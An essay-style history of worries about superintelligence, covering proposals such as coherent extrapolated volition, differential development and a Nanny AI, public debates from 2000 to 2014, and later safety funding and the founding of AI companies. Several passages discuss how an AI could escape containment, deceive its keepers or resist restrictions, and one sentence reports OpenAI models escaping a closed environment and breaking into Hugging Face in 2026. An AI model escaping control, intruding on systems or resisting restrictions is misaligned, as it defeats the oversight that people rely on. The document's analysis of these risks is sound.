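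Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence with goals that made it safe. He called this Friendly AI and defined it in 2001 as AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even when it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work of making a machine friendly into three tasks: keeping its goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and specifying goals in a way that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. He thought the third was the hardest. For example, a system trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also thought careless developers would gain an advantage over time, because faster computers help people who work by blind trial and error but don't help make a machine friendly.

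He proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal, under which the AI would do what people would want if they knew and understood more. He explained it with an imaginary man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. The AI would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity, on much harder questions.

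To do this, the AI would work out what each person would choose with more knowledge and more time to think. It would also consider what sort of person each wants to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI would disregard the wish to kill. It would then estimate how people would influence one another as they learned, and look for wishes these wiser people would share.

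Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so the AI would not simply follow the majority. He also wanted it to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to combine, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down. Two days after drafting the rules about agreement, he decided that they might not belong in the first version, because they could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to remove.

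Yudkowsky had good reason not to simply give the machine a list of moral principles. Humans have hundreds of drives, and a machine that respected only ten of them would ignore the rest. It might, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their freedom. A machine with a fixed goal would also stop its makers from correcting the list. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that the first version work out what people would want to replace it with. The programmers could then make mistakes anywhere except in the part of the machine meant to find and correct mistakes.

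Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it before the AI acted, but he left the matter open. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and a judge today might veto moral progress in the same way. Without a judge, however, everyone would have to trust the AI's account of what their better selves would want.

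Yudkowsky was firmer about the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a bigger vote than anyone else. To test this, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side would agree to follow the other's values, but both might accept a plan that included everybody. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the result as new code that has the most coherent support across the whole human species. Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The programmers would choose the method, and nobody would have asked the rest of humanity whether it wanted to be extrapolated.

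### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and very profitable. A ban that is sometimes broken may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single escape could end humanity. People can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first.

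His policy of differential technological development was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

He wanted to speed up superintelligence, among other technologies, because it could protect against nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 10% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 2%, the chance is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%.

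The answer changes if hurrying makes superintelligence more dangerous. If having less time to prepare raises its risk from 10% to 30%, the chance of survival falls to 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%, and waiting would have been better. So people following the same policy might race or delay, depending on how much safety work they could do in the extra time.

Later writers applied the policy within AI. In the version that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, progress on AI safety would stay ahead of progress on AI capabilities. But nobody can be sure which research advances safety and which advances capabilities. Better communication networks might give a dangerous AI more machines to take over, or they might be harder to attack. Some writers wanted developers to wait until they knew which designs were safe, while others wanted them to start at once, when primitive computers and programming tools would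 keep progress gradual.

### A nanny for humanity

Goertzel doubted that anyone could build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI in time, because it seemed to need astounding breakthroughs, while human-level AI might need only a series of moderate ones. As a stopgap, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a limited system that would look after the world while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity.

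The Nanny AI would be more intelligent than people, have access to surveillance systems everywhere, and control a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease and scarcity and stop anybody from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly disinclined to change its goals, raise its own intelligence quickly, or do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

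He argued that people can't halt technology and that small groups can do more and more damage with it. He imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. Ordinary governments would be too slow to catch them. He thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny would be temporary. His article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allowed for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

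Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought making a Nanny safe would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems of Friendly AI, according to the wiki entry *nanny ai*. Goertzel argued that a Nanny would be easier because it would not radically redesign itself, so its makers needn't work out how to keep its goals stable while it did. That would remove one of Yudkowsky's three tasks, but it was one he considered relatively straightforward in theory. The task he considered hardest, specifying goals that don't get everyone killed, remains for any machine that controls the world's robots.

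Steve Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources did not worry Goertzel, who thought it applied mainly to systems competing with rivals of similar strength. This reply is weak because Omohundro's chess robot has no rival either. A Nanny whose goal was to step down after 200 years would do so, but its makers would have to have given it exactly that goal.

The Nanny's limits would not be reassuring. Goertzel suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, in which case people couldn't overrule it. He told it to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He replied "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw after the Nanny had started work.

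### Who decides, and how many attempts they get

| Plan | Who decides | Slow down? | Must it work first time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's intelligence amplification | Many engineers and users | No | No, though the gains in power may be hard to reverse |
| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | A small team chooses the method; humanity's predicted wishes choose the goals | No, finish before careless developers do | The part that corrects mistakes must |
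| Bostrom's differential development | Governments and research funders | Only dangerous technologies; in 2002 he wanted superintelligence early | Policies can change, but a catastrophe allows no second try |
| Goertzel's Nanny AI | Leading governments together, or one group acting alone | Yes, for up to 200 years | Mostly, since the Nanny resists changes to its goals |

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both relied on one powerful machine, so a mistake in building it could affect everyone at once. Vinge's projects were small and separate, and people could abandon those that went badly, but the projects could not stop someone else from building an indifferent superintelligence in the meantime. Bostrom's policy might at least delay such a machine, if governments agreed on what to delay.

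Sotala and Yampolskiy compared the proposals and supported regulation, despite doubts about how to make it work, because they thought an AI arms race was one of the worst possibilities. For the long term, they had more hope for machines that learn human values or have minds built somewhat like human ones.

### What the public would have to do

Vinge's plan needs no public campaign. Companies would develop many of his tools for profit, and people would buy them because they were useful.

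Yudkowsky needed money and a few exceptional researchers. He thought arguing over what goals a friendly machine should have was easy and enjoyable but distracted from the technical work. He wanted the designers to be afraid, and was dismayed that most people who proposed moral rules for AI did so "without the slightest hint of fear".

Bostrom's plan depended on public support. He wanted people to know about the risks so that they could debate countermeasures, and he wanted treaties because one reckless country could endanger everyone, however careful the others were. In an extreme case, such as a country that refused to control self-copying nanomachines, he thought other countries might have to use force. Democracies would find that difficult without public support, and they could not wait for a disaster to persuade people, since the disaster might kill everyone.

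Goertzel's plan would require people to accept worldwide surveillance and something close to a world government, unless one group installed the Nanny without their consent. He called the idea odious and said it irritated him, but he expected governments to cooperate more readily once their leaders saw the risks of new technology. He therefore needed people to worry about technology in general, but not so much about AI that they refused to put one in charge. That helps to explain why he could propose such a drastic plan and still object to the "Scary Idea".

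Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that regulation also needs the support of the people it regulates. Developers who think the fears are overblown may follow the letter of the law and ignore its purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mentioned a suggestion by Goertzel and a colleague that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made human-level AI seem possible to everyone, as the Soviet satellite did for space travel. By then there might be too little time to negotiate a treaty.

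But frightened governments might not cooperate. The economist James Miller, whose work the survey also covers, suggested that a country losing the race to build such a system might start a nuclear war to stop its rival. Leaders who fear the machine itself have a reason to agree on limits, but those who mainly fear that another country will own it have a reason to hurry.

### The choice restated in 2025

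The futurist David Wood, who calls himself a singularitarian in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, returned to these questions in a November 2025 blog post, *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025). He contrasts a negative singularity, which he also calls "Catastrophic General Intelligence", with "sustainable superabundance for all". He thinks warnings are necessary, because people who feel no urgency will do too little too late, but that panic is counterproductive and a sense of doom weakens people psychologically. He argues that people who hope AI will cure ageing won't give up that hope if the only alternative on offer is a pause.

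Wood wants developers to offer a safer kind of AI instead, one that has no will of its own and can be inspected. His examples include the "Scientist AI" favoured by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the "Tool AI" favoured by Anthony Aguirre. He compares safer AI to clean energy, which people will adopt without being asked to make sacrifices once it costs less than dirty energy. If safer AI could deliver the same cures, developers would have no reason to prefer the dangerous kind.

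The comparison works only if the safer systems are as useful. A kettle runs equally well on electricity from wind or coal, but an AI system that can't act by itself can't do all the work of one that can. Vinge made much the same objection to built-in rules in 1993. Wood accepts that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw, and that powerful interests will resist the change.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, objects to treating alignment as the only thing that matters. On the view it rejects, people either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and let the aligned AI solve everything else. Forethought expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which would leave people very little time for decisions about anything besides alignment.

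The forecast combines two trends. Each year, AI systems needed about a tenth as much computing power to run at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5 times. Once AI systems matched human researchers, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The forecast assumes that the trends last until AI can replace human researchers. Slow physical experiments would also hold some fields back.

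The paper illustrates what such speed would do to politics by supposing that the last hundred years had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could let whoever controlled it take over the world. Forethought also lists new weapons, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds among the problems that alignment alone would not solve. Aligned AI might help with some of these, but others could arrive first. An agreement to share power has to come early, while several parties still have power to bargain with. Forethought therefore recommends spreading data centres and chip production across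 democratic countries, and starting now on laws for digital minds and property in space. It also wants to raise awareness, mainly so that people who have to decide in a hurry will already understand the issues.

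## The first public dispute over fear, 2000 to 2014

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction, and he was alarmed to hear from someone he respected that they were close. He began to wonder why so few other people were worried.

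### Joy's call to give up some research

Joy published his fears in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a cover story for Wired magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A single engineered germ or tiny robot can become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also thought a small group might soon need only knowledge to do as much damage as a nuclear weapon, which takes rare materials and a large organisation to build. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for intelligent robots.

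Joy considered building defences but decided against them. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines to hunt down dangerous ones, but Joy thought the shield might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. As precedents, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

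Joy admitted that relinquishment would be hard to enforce. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report their colleagues. His precedent is also weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and secretly kept making biological weapons on a huge scale.

When Joy raised the subject, people who knew about the dangers told him that none of this was new and that universities were full of bioethicists studying it. "I don't know where these people hide their fear," he wrote. He thought fear was the natural response to the facts and hoped it would make people cautious while they could still change course.

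*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the futurist website Extropy.org, attacked Joy's "public show of ignorance" of earlier work and called relinquishment unrealistic. The first complaint doesn't show that Joy was wrong. The second is more serious, because a country that relinquished a technology would want to be sure its rivals had too.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2010, people who expected and wanted superintelligence were having the argument among themselves. Ben Goertzel was an adviser to the Singularity Institute and had been its director of research. The institute had helped pay for OpenCog, his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. But when he blogged about his work that year, readers who shared the institute's outlook wrote that they hoped he would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody.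 One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might do this, but said he had never seen a clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together from claims he had often heard.

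Goertzel found it plausible that a mind picked at random would not be friendly to people. But he thought human values were fairly robust, and doubted that a machine with roughly human values would soon stop respecting them. He didn't expect a sudden leap in ability before some machine had plainly matched a highly intelligent person, and he had no strong view about how a leap would turn out. One reader objected that Goertzel had misunderstood the worry about values, which was mainly that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to put human values into a machine at all, not that nearly correct values would drift.

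Goertzel also thought the idea would do harm if many people believed it. Researchers would stop building AGI and publishing on it, and work instead on proofs of safety he considered unattainable. He wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved. People could then decide what to do next, and might even choose to pause. He suggested, half joking, that anyone who held back beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was killing his grandmother, since people were dying of diseases that AGI might cure.

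The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2014), in *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk*, later put the number of deaths from old age at 36 million a year. If AGI would prevent all of them, a one-year delay for the sake of caution would let about half a percent of the 7 billion people alive at the time die. Counting only those people, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than half a percentage point. The argument from disease is therefore a good reason to avoid pointless delay, but only a weak objection to a delay that makes AGI even slightly safer.

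In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, began a published debate with Goertzel by listing what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). A reader asked how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and still not understand the alarm. Goertzel had already answered in 2010 that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely. That is a fair reply to people who call extinction highly likely, but people also take precautions against unlikely disasters.

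### Publicity and ridicule

On 11 January 2011 the American public radio network NPR broadcast a short item about the Singularity, with interviews at the institute. Supporters discussed it on the forum LessWrong, under a post by arundelo (2011), *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. The item opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also included a quotation from *The Terminator*, followed by a remark that people at the institute hated such references. Some listeners were still pleased, because earlier coverage had taken the idea less seriously. One of them cringed, however, because the only quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky included the words "intergalactic civilization".

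The supporters disagreed about whom the institute should try to reach. One thought the word "Singularity" in its name would put off academics, but that the public would much rather read about superhuman AI destroying an intergalactic civilisation than read an academic treatment of the problem. Another wanted to start with mass unemployment, which sounded less apocalyptic. A third quoted the AI researcher Eray Özkural, who complained that the institute made AGI code "look like a nuclear warhead" and asked whether it was trying to stop researchers from getting funding.

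The same month, Michael Anissimov, whom Digital Podcast lists as the institute's media director, wrote a blog post calling the Singularity the biggest threat to humanity. He argued that people can survive only within a narrow range of conditions, and that a powerful AGI indifferent to human preferences might change the temperature or the atmosphere for its own purposes. He wanted people to stop assuming that a machine would pick up human morality without anyone doing the hard work of programming it in.

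Kyle Munkittrick, a bioethics graduate who blogged for Discover magazine, noticed that he grew sceptical whenever Anissimov described an AGI as doing something. In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) argued that an AGI would in practice be unable to act outside computers. He thought engineers could keep it on a closed network, and that the scientists who had helped program it would be too clever to let it trick them. Even if it got out, he argued, it would need people to do physical tasks for it. He advised people not to worry until robots did all the work in the economy.

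Readers pointed out that a program on the internet could earn money and pay people to do things for it. One doubted that anybody would try to contain an AGI, because developers would want useful results as soon as possible. Another mentioned the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs helped knock hundreds of points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes, with no robots involved. Munkittrick narrowed his claim in reply. He said an AGI could seriously damage communications, but could not go straight from there to wiping out humanity, because it would still depend on people for raw materials, machinery and electricity. He conceded that a world full of networked robots would pose a different kind of threat, but thought it was a long way off.

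In 2012 the blogger Nikola Danaylov argued both for and against fearing the Singularity. In May he published *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (2012), in which he begins with extinction and slavery and ends by asking readers whether they are "very, very afraid". In August he followed it with *Top 10 Reasons We Should NOT Fear The Singularity* (2012), which begins with immortality and freedom. The ninth reason in both lists, almost word for word, is that all the matter in the universe may eventually become part of a vast computer.

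Danaylov concluded that people should fear ignorance and lack of preparation, and he compared the Singularity to flying, which trained pilots have made safe. But aviation became safe partly because engineers studied crashes and fixed their causes. Nobody could do the same for a superintelligence if its first failure killed everyone.

Many people who worked on AI saw nothing to fear. In January 2013, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price wrote about the danger in the New York Times. Dechter (2013), a researcher who had spent many months working on an AI algorithm, replied in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried".

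### Why the institute dropped the word

On the day Dechter replied to Price, the Singularity Institute announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The immediate reason was that in December 2012 it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had founded. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the deal so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

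The deal explains why the institute dropped its old name, and its plans help explain the new one. In its market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute also wanted to spend more on technical research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that its community of supporters was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. By his account, years of public warnings and conferences had brought in recruits, and the institute could now turn to other work. The institute did not say that fear had been a mistake, and its mission stayed the same.

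### The strategy conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is mostly about technical questions, but towards the end they argue about how to get other people to take the danger seriously.

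Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a small team, and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. He wanted MIRI to convince AI researchers that the danger was real, and to persuade them to be careful and to work on the problem. He expected people to become serious and start to cooperate once they recognised a technology as dangerous. He added that it was "not that hard" to get powerful people's support after telling them a technology might affect national security.

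Yudkowsky thought it was very hard to make governments understand the danger of unfriendly AI. He recalled the physicist Leo Szilard, who got Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter warning about nuclear chain reactions, and doubted that a president would still act on such a letter. He ranked several dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He thought governments could understand the first three but not the last two. Famous AI scientists might get $100 million from politicians to build AI against terrorists, he thought, but he was less sure that anyone could explain to politicians why AI had to be friendly.

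Amodei was more hopeful. He said that NASA took the risk from asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the American military research agency, had for a time refused to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky replied that the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, had tried and failed to interest academics in the dangers of nanotechnology. He also described, with little faith in it, the theory that everyone would take the problem seriously after some "watershed moment" when AI was obviously close. Amodei said he had proposed that theory himself.

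They also disagreed about how to approach researchers. Amodei thought a plain English account of the problem and why it mattered would be enough, because clever people would do the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else would take it up. In a later conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt suggested talking about badly engineered systems and "unacceptable software errors". Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper in that style, but said some people weren't excited by it. Steinhardt's approach might have won over engineers who dismissed scenarios like *The Terminator*, but it could also have made the risk of extinction sound like an ordinary software bug.

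### Could fear itself create the danger?

The blogger Singularity Utopia argued in March 2014 that the only real danger from AI came from the people who feared it. Frightened researchers would restrict AI systems, the systems would want their freedom, and the result might be a war like the American Civil War, which was fought over slavery. Singularity Utopia thought AI would have no other reason to fight people, because space contained so many resources. The blogger borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when someone wrongly expects a marriage to fail and behaves in ways that make it fail.

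The blogger had put these points to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the centre, was too busy to answer in full, but recommended Steve Omohundro's work on the drives of AI systems. This was a good recommendation, because Omohundro had predicted that a machine would resist restrictions that get in the way of its goals. Removing the restrictions would leave people facing a powerful machine with the same goals. Singularity Utopia avoided this difficulty by assuming that any sufficiently intelligent being would see that making endless paperclips is idiotic.

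### Which predictions people could check

Joy thought it quite likely that within twenty years a breakthrough in nanotechnology would lead to machines that assemble almost anything from molecules. That didn't happen, but his expectation of intelligent machines by about 2030 looks much more accurate.

Later events have weakened Munkittrick's original claim. He said an AGI couldn't use a car, for example, because it had no autopilot, but driverless taxis now carry passengers. Companies routinely connect AI systems to the internet, as one of his readers predicted, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a closed environment. But people still mine ore and maintain power stations, so his narrower claim about sudden extinction remains somewhat plausible.

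Investors have since spent enormous sums on AI, so Özkural's worry that fear would cut off funding did not come true. Goertzel was right, at least up to 2026, that warnings would not stop the AI race.

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and his visitors is harder to settle. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. Karnofsky and Amodei were therefore right that researchers could come to share the concern. But they had also predicted that people would rally and take useful action, and a survey of opinions can't show whether that happened. The researchers also answered after AI had improved dramatically, so they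 may have been persuaded more by that progress than by the warnings, as Amodei's watershed theory would suggest.

Alexander also uses the 2013 conversation to answer people who think AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. Amodei was discussing the danger before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, which is good evidence that he didn't make it up to sell anything. In 2013, though, he often argued that things were less bad than Yudkowsky thought. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval, Amodei and Steinhardt found Yudkowsky's example of endless smiley faces implausible.

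To check Goertzel's claim that widespread fear would do harm, people would need to know how AI would have developed if nobody had been afraid. Singularity Utopia's prediction of a war of liberation can't be tested until a machine wants its freedom. But researchers can test a related idea that doesn't depend on a machine wanting freedom. They can train one AI model on stories about hostile machines and another without them, then compare how the two behave.

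## What the fear did to AI development and safety research, 2014 to 2024

Until 2014, the people arguing about fear of AI had little money and few readers outside their own circle, but both changed within a year. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. In October Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, likened AI to "summoning the demon". socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) repeated the remark when he gave money for safety research. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

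The immediate effects of these warnings are fairly easy to trace because payments, jobs and laws leave records. Their overall effect is much harder to judge, because documents can show that a man who feared superintelligence founded a company, but not whether AI would have advanced more slowly without him.

### Money and people

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a small group of volunteers in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. The letter asked for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and many leading AI researchers signed it. Musk then gave the institute $10 million. According to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading researchers thought AI safety was important and that he agreed. Musk was plainly afraid, but he gave the money after a calm letter from experts, so fear alone doesn't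 explain the donation.

The institute planned to award about $6 million in its first round of grants. Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of Holden Karnofsky's work at GiveWell, followed the process closely, and Dario Amodei helped it review the applications. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000, and the institute funded 37 projects. Three aimed to teach AI systems what people want by having them observe human behavior. Others dealt with weapons, jobs and machines that can explain their decisions. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that £1 million would go to Bostrom's institute and its counterpart at Cambridge.

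Open Philanthropy thought some of these projects would probably have found money elsewhere. It also noticed that few of the winning projects used deep learning, the method behind nearly all the powerful systems that followed. It suspected that small budgets and long application forms had deterred some strong teams. The grants did more to establish AI safety as a subject academics could work on than to solve its problems.

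Much larger sums followed. Longterm Wiki, relying on an analysis posted on LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of its total giving, including about $46 million in 2023. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million in 2025, though it warns that many of its figures are best guesses. The companies building AI raised far more. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about three times what Open Philanthropy spent on safety in eight years.

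The number of people working on AI safety also grew. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, law and campaigning. The post describes its figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

The early figures are less reliable. The analysis assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the company's first year. This gives about 50 people for 2015. A reader who was in the field at the time recalled 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Even so, the field grew at least twentyfold in ten years.

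Technical research began to grow quickly around 2020, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 and three years before the best-known warnings of extinction. Better AI may therefore have attracted more researchers than fear did. Policy work began to grow faster around 2023, when ChatGPT and the public warnings were both in the news, so their effects are hard to separate. Neither kind of work grew as fast as the industry. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

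### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another, stronger letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped. In July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described the two men as competing to build a superintelligence that would save humanity from extinction.

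On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped invent deep learning. Hinton had just left Google. Alexander reports that Hinton put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 50%.

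Governments responded more visibly to the second letter than companies had to the first. Eight days after it appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for dealing with severe risks.

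The warnings probably influenced what governments did about AI more than whether they acted, since ChatGPT had made AI a subject they had to address. The dates suggest that the warnings helped, but Britain had already committed £100 million in April 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. At that stage, ministers talked as much about adopting AI as about controlling it.

The institutes are the clearest public gain of the decade because they gave governments their own experts, who could examine a model without relying on its developer's claims. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published results from joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The pause letter achieved much less of what its signatories asked for, although it may have made people more willing to sign the later, vaguer statement.

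### Did fear start the race?

The most damaging charge against the people who gave these warnings is that they created the companies they now worry about. People who feared AI did play some part in creating several of the best-known AI companies.

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence, but few investors were interested. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm put £1.4 million into the company, which became DeepMind. Its founders believed they were the right people to build the technology because they understood the risks.

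Hassabis later told Musk that moving to Mars would not protect people from superintelligent machines, which could follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to its work. Google bought the company for $650 million after agreeing to set up an independent ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In July 2015 Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, the head of Google, who looked forward to people merging with machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk no longer had any control over DeepMind and thought Page was careless about the danger.

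Altman, who then ran a company that funded start-ups, had published his own warning that February, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine would more likely be indifferent than evil, like people washing their hands, who don't hate the bacteria but want them out of the way. He recommended Bostrom's book. He also said that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, and called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the risk as impossible or very distant.

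Three months later Altman wrote to Musk, in a message that appears in the *OpenAI email archives*, that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the benefit of the world. In June he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy men should govern it, with safety as "a first-class requirement". OpenAI opened at the end of the year.

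Altman reasons that superintelligence is dangerous and nobody can prevent it, so careful people should build it before careless ones do. Anyone who accepts both premises and trusts himself more than his rivals can use the same argument, including against OpenAI. Amodei and others left OpenAI because they thought its deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial, and about fifteen of them founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk used much the same argument as Altman when he started xAI.

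The founders of OpenAI also feared one another. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that in 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worried that Musk himself might gain "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Much of the race therefore came from fear of who would control AGI, which is a reason to hurry even for someone who thinks AGI can be made safe.

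Fear also led people to try to prevent a race. According to Alexander, Amodei said in July 2017 that he worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. OpenAI's technical safety team was then Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who told OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

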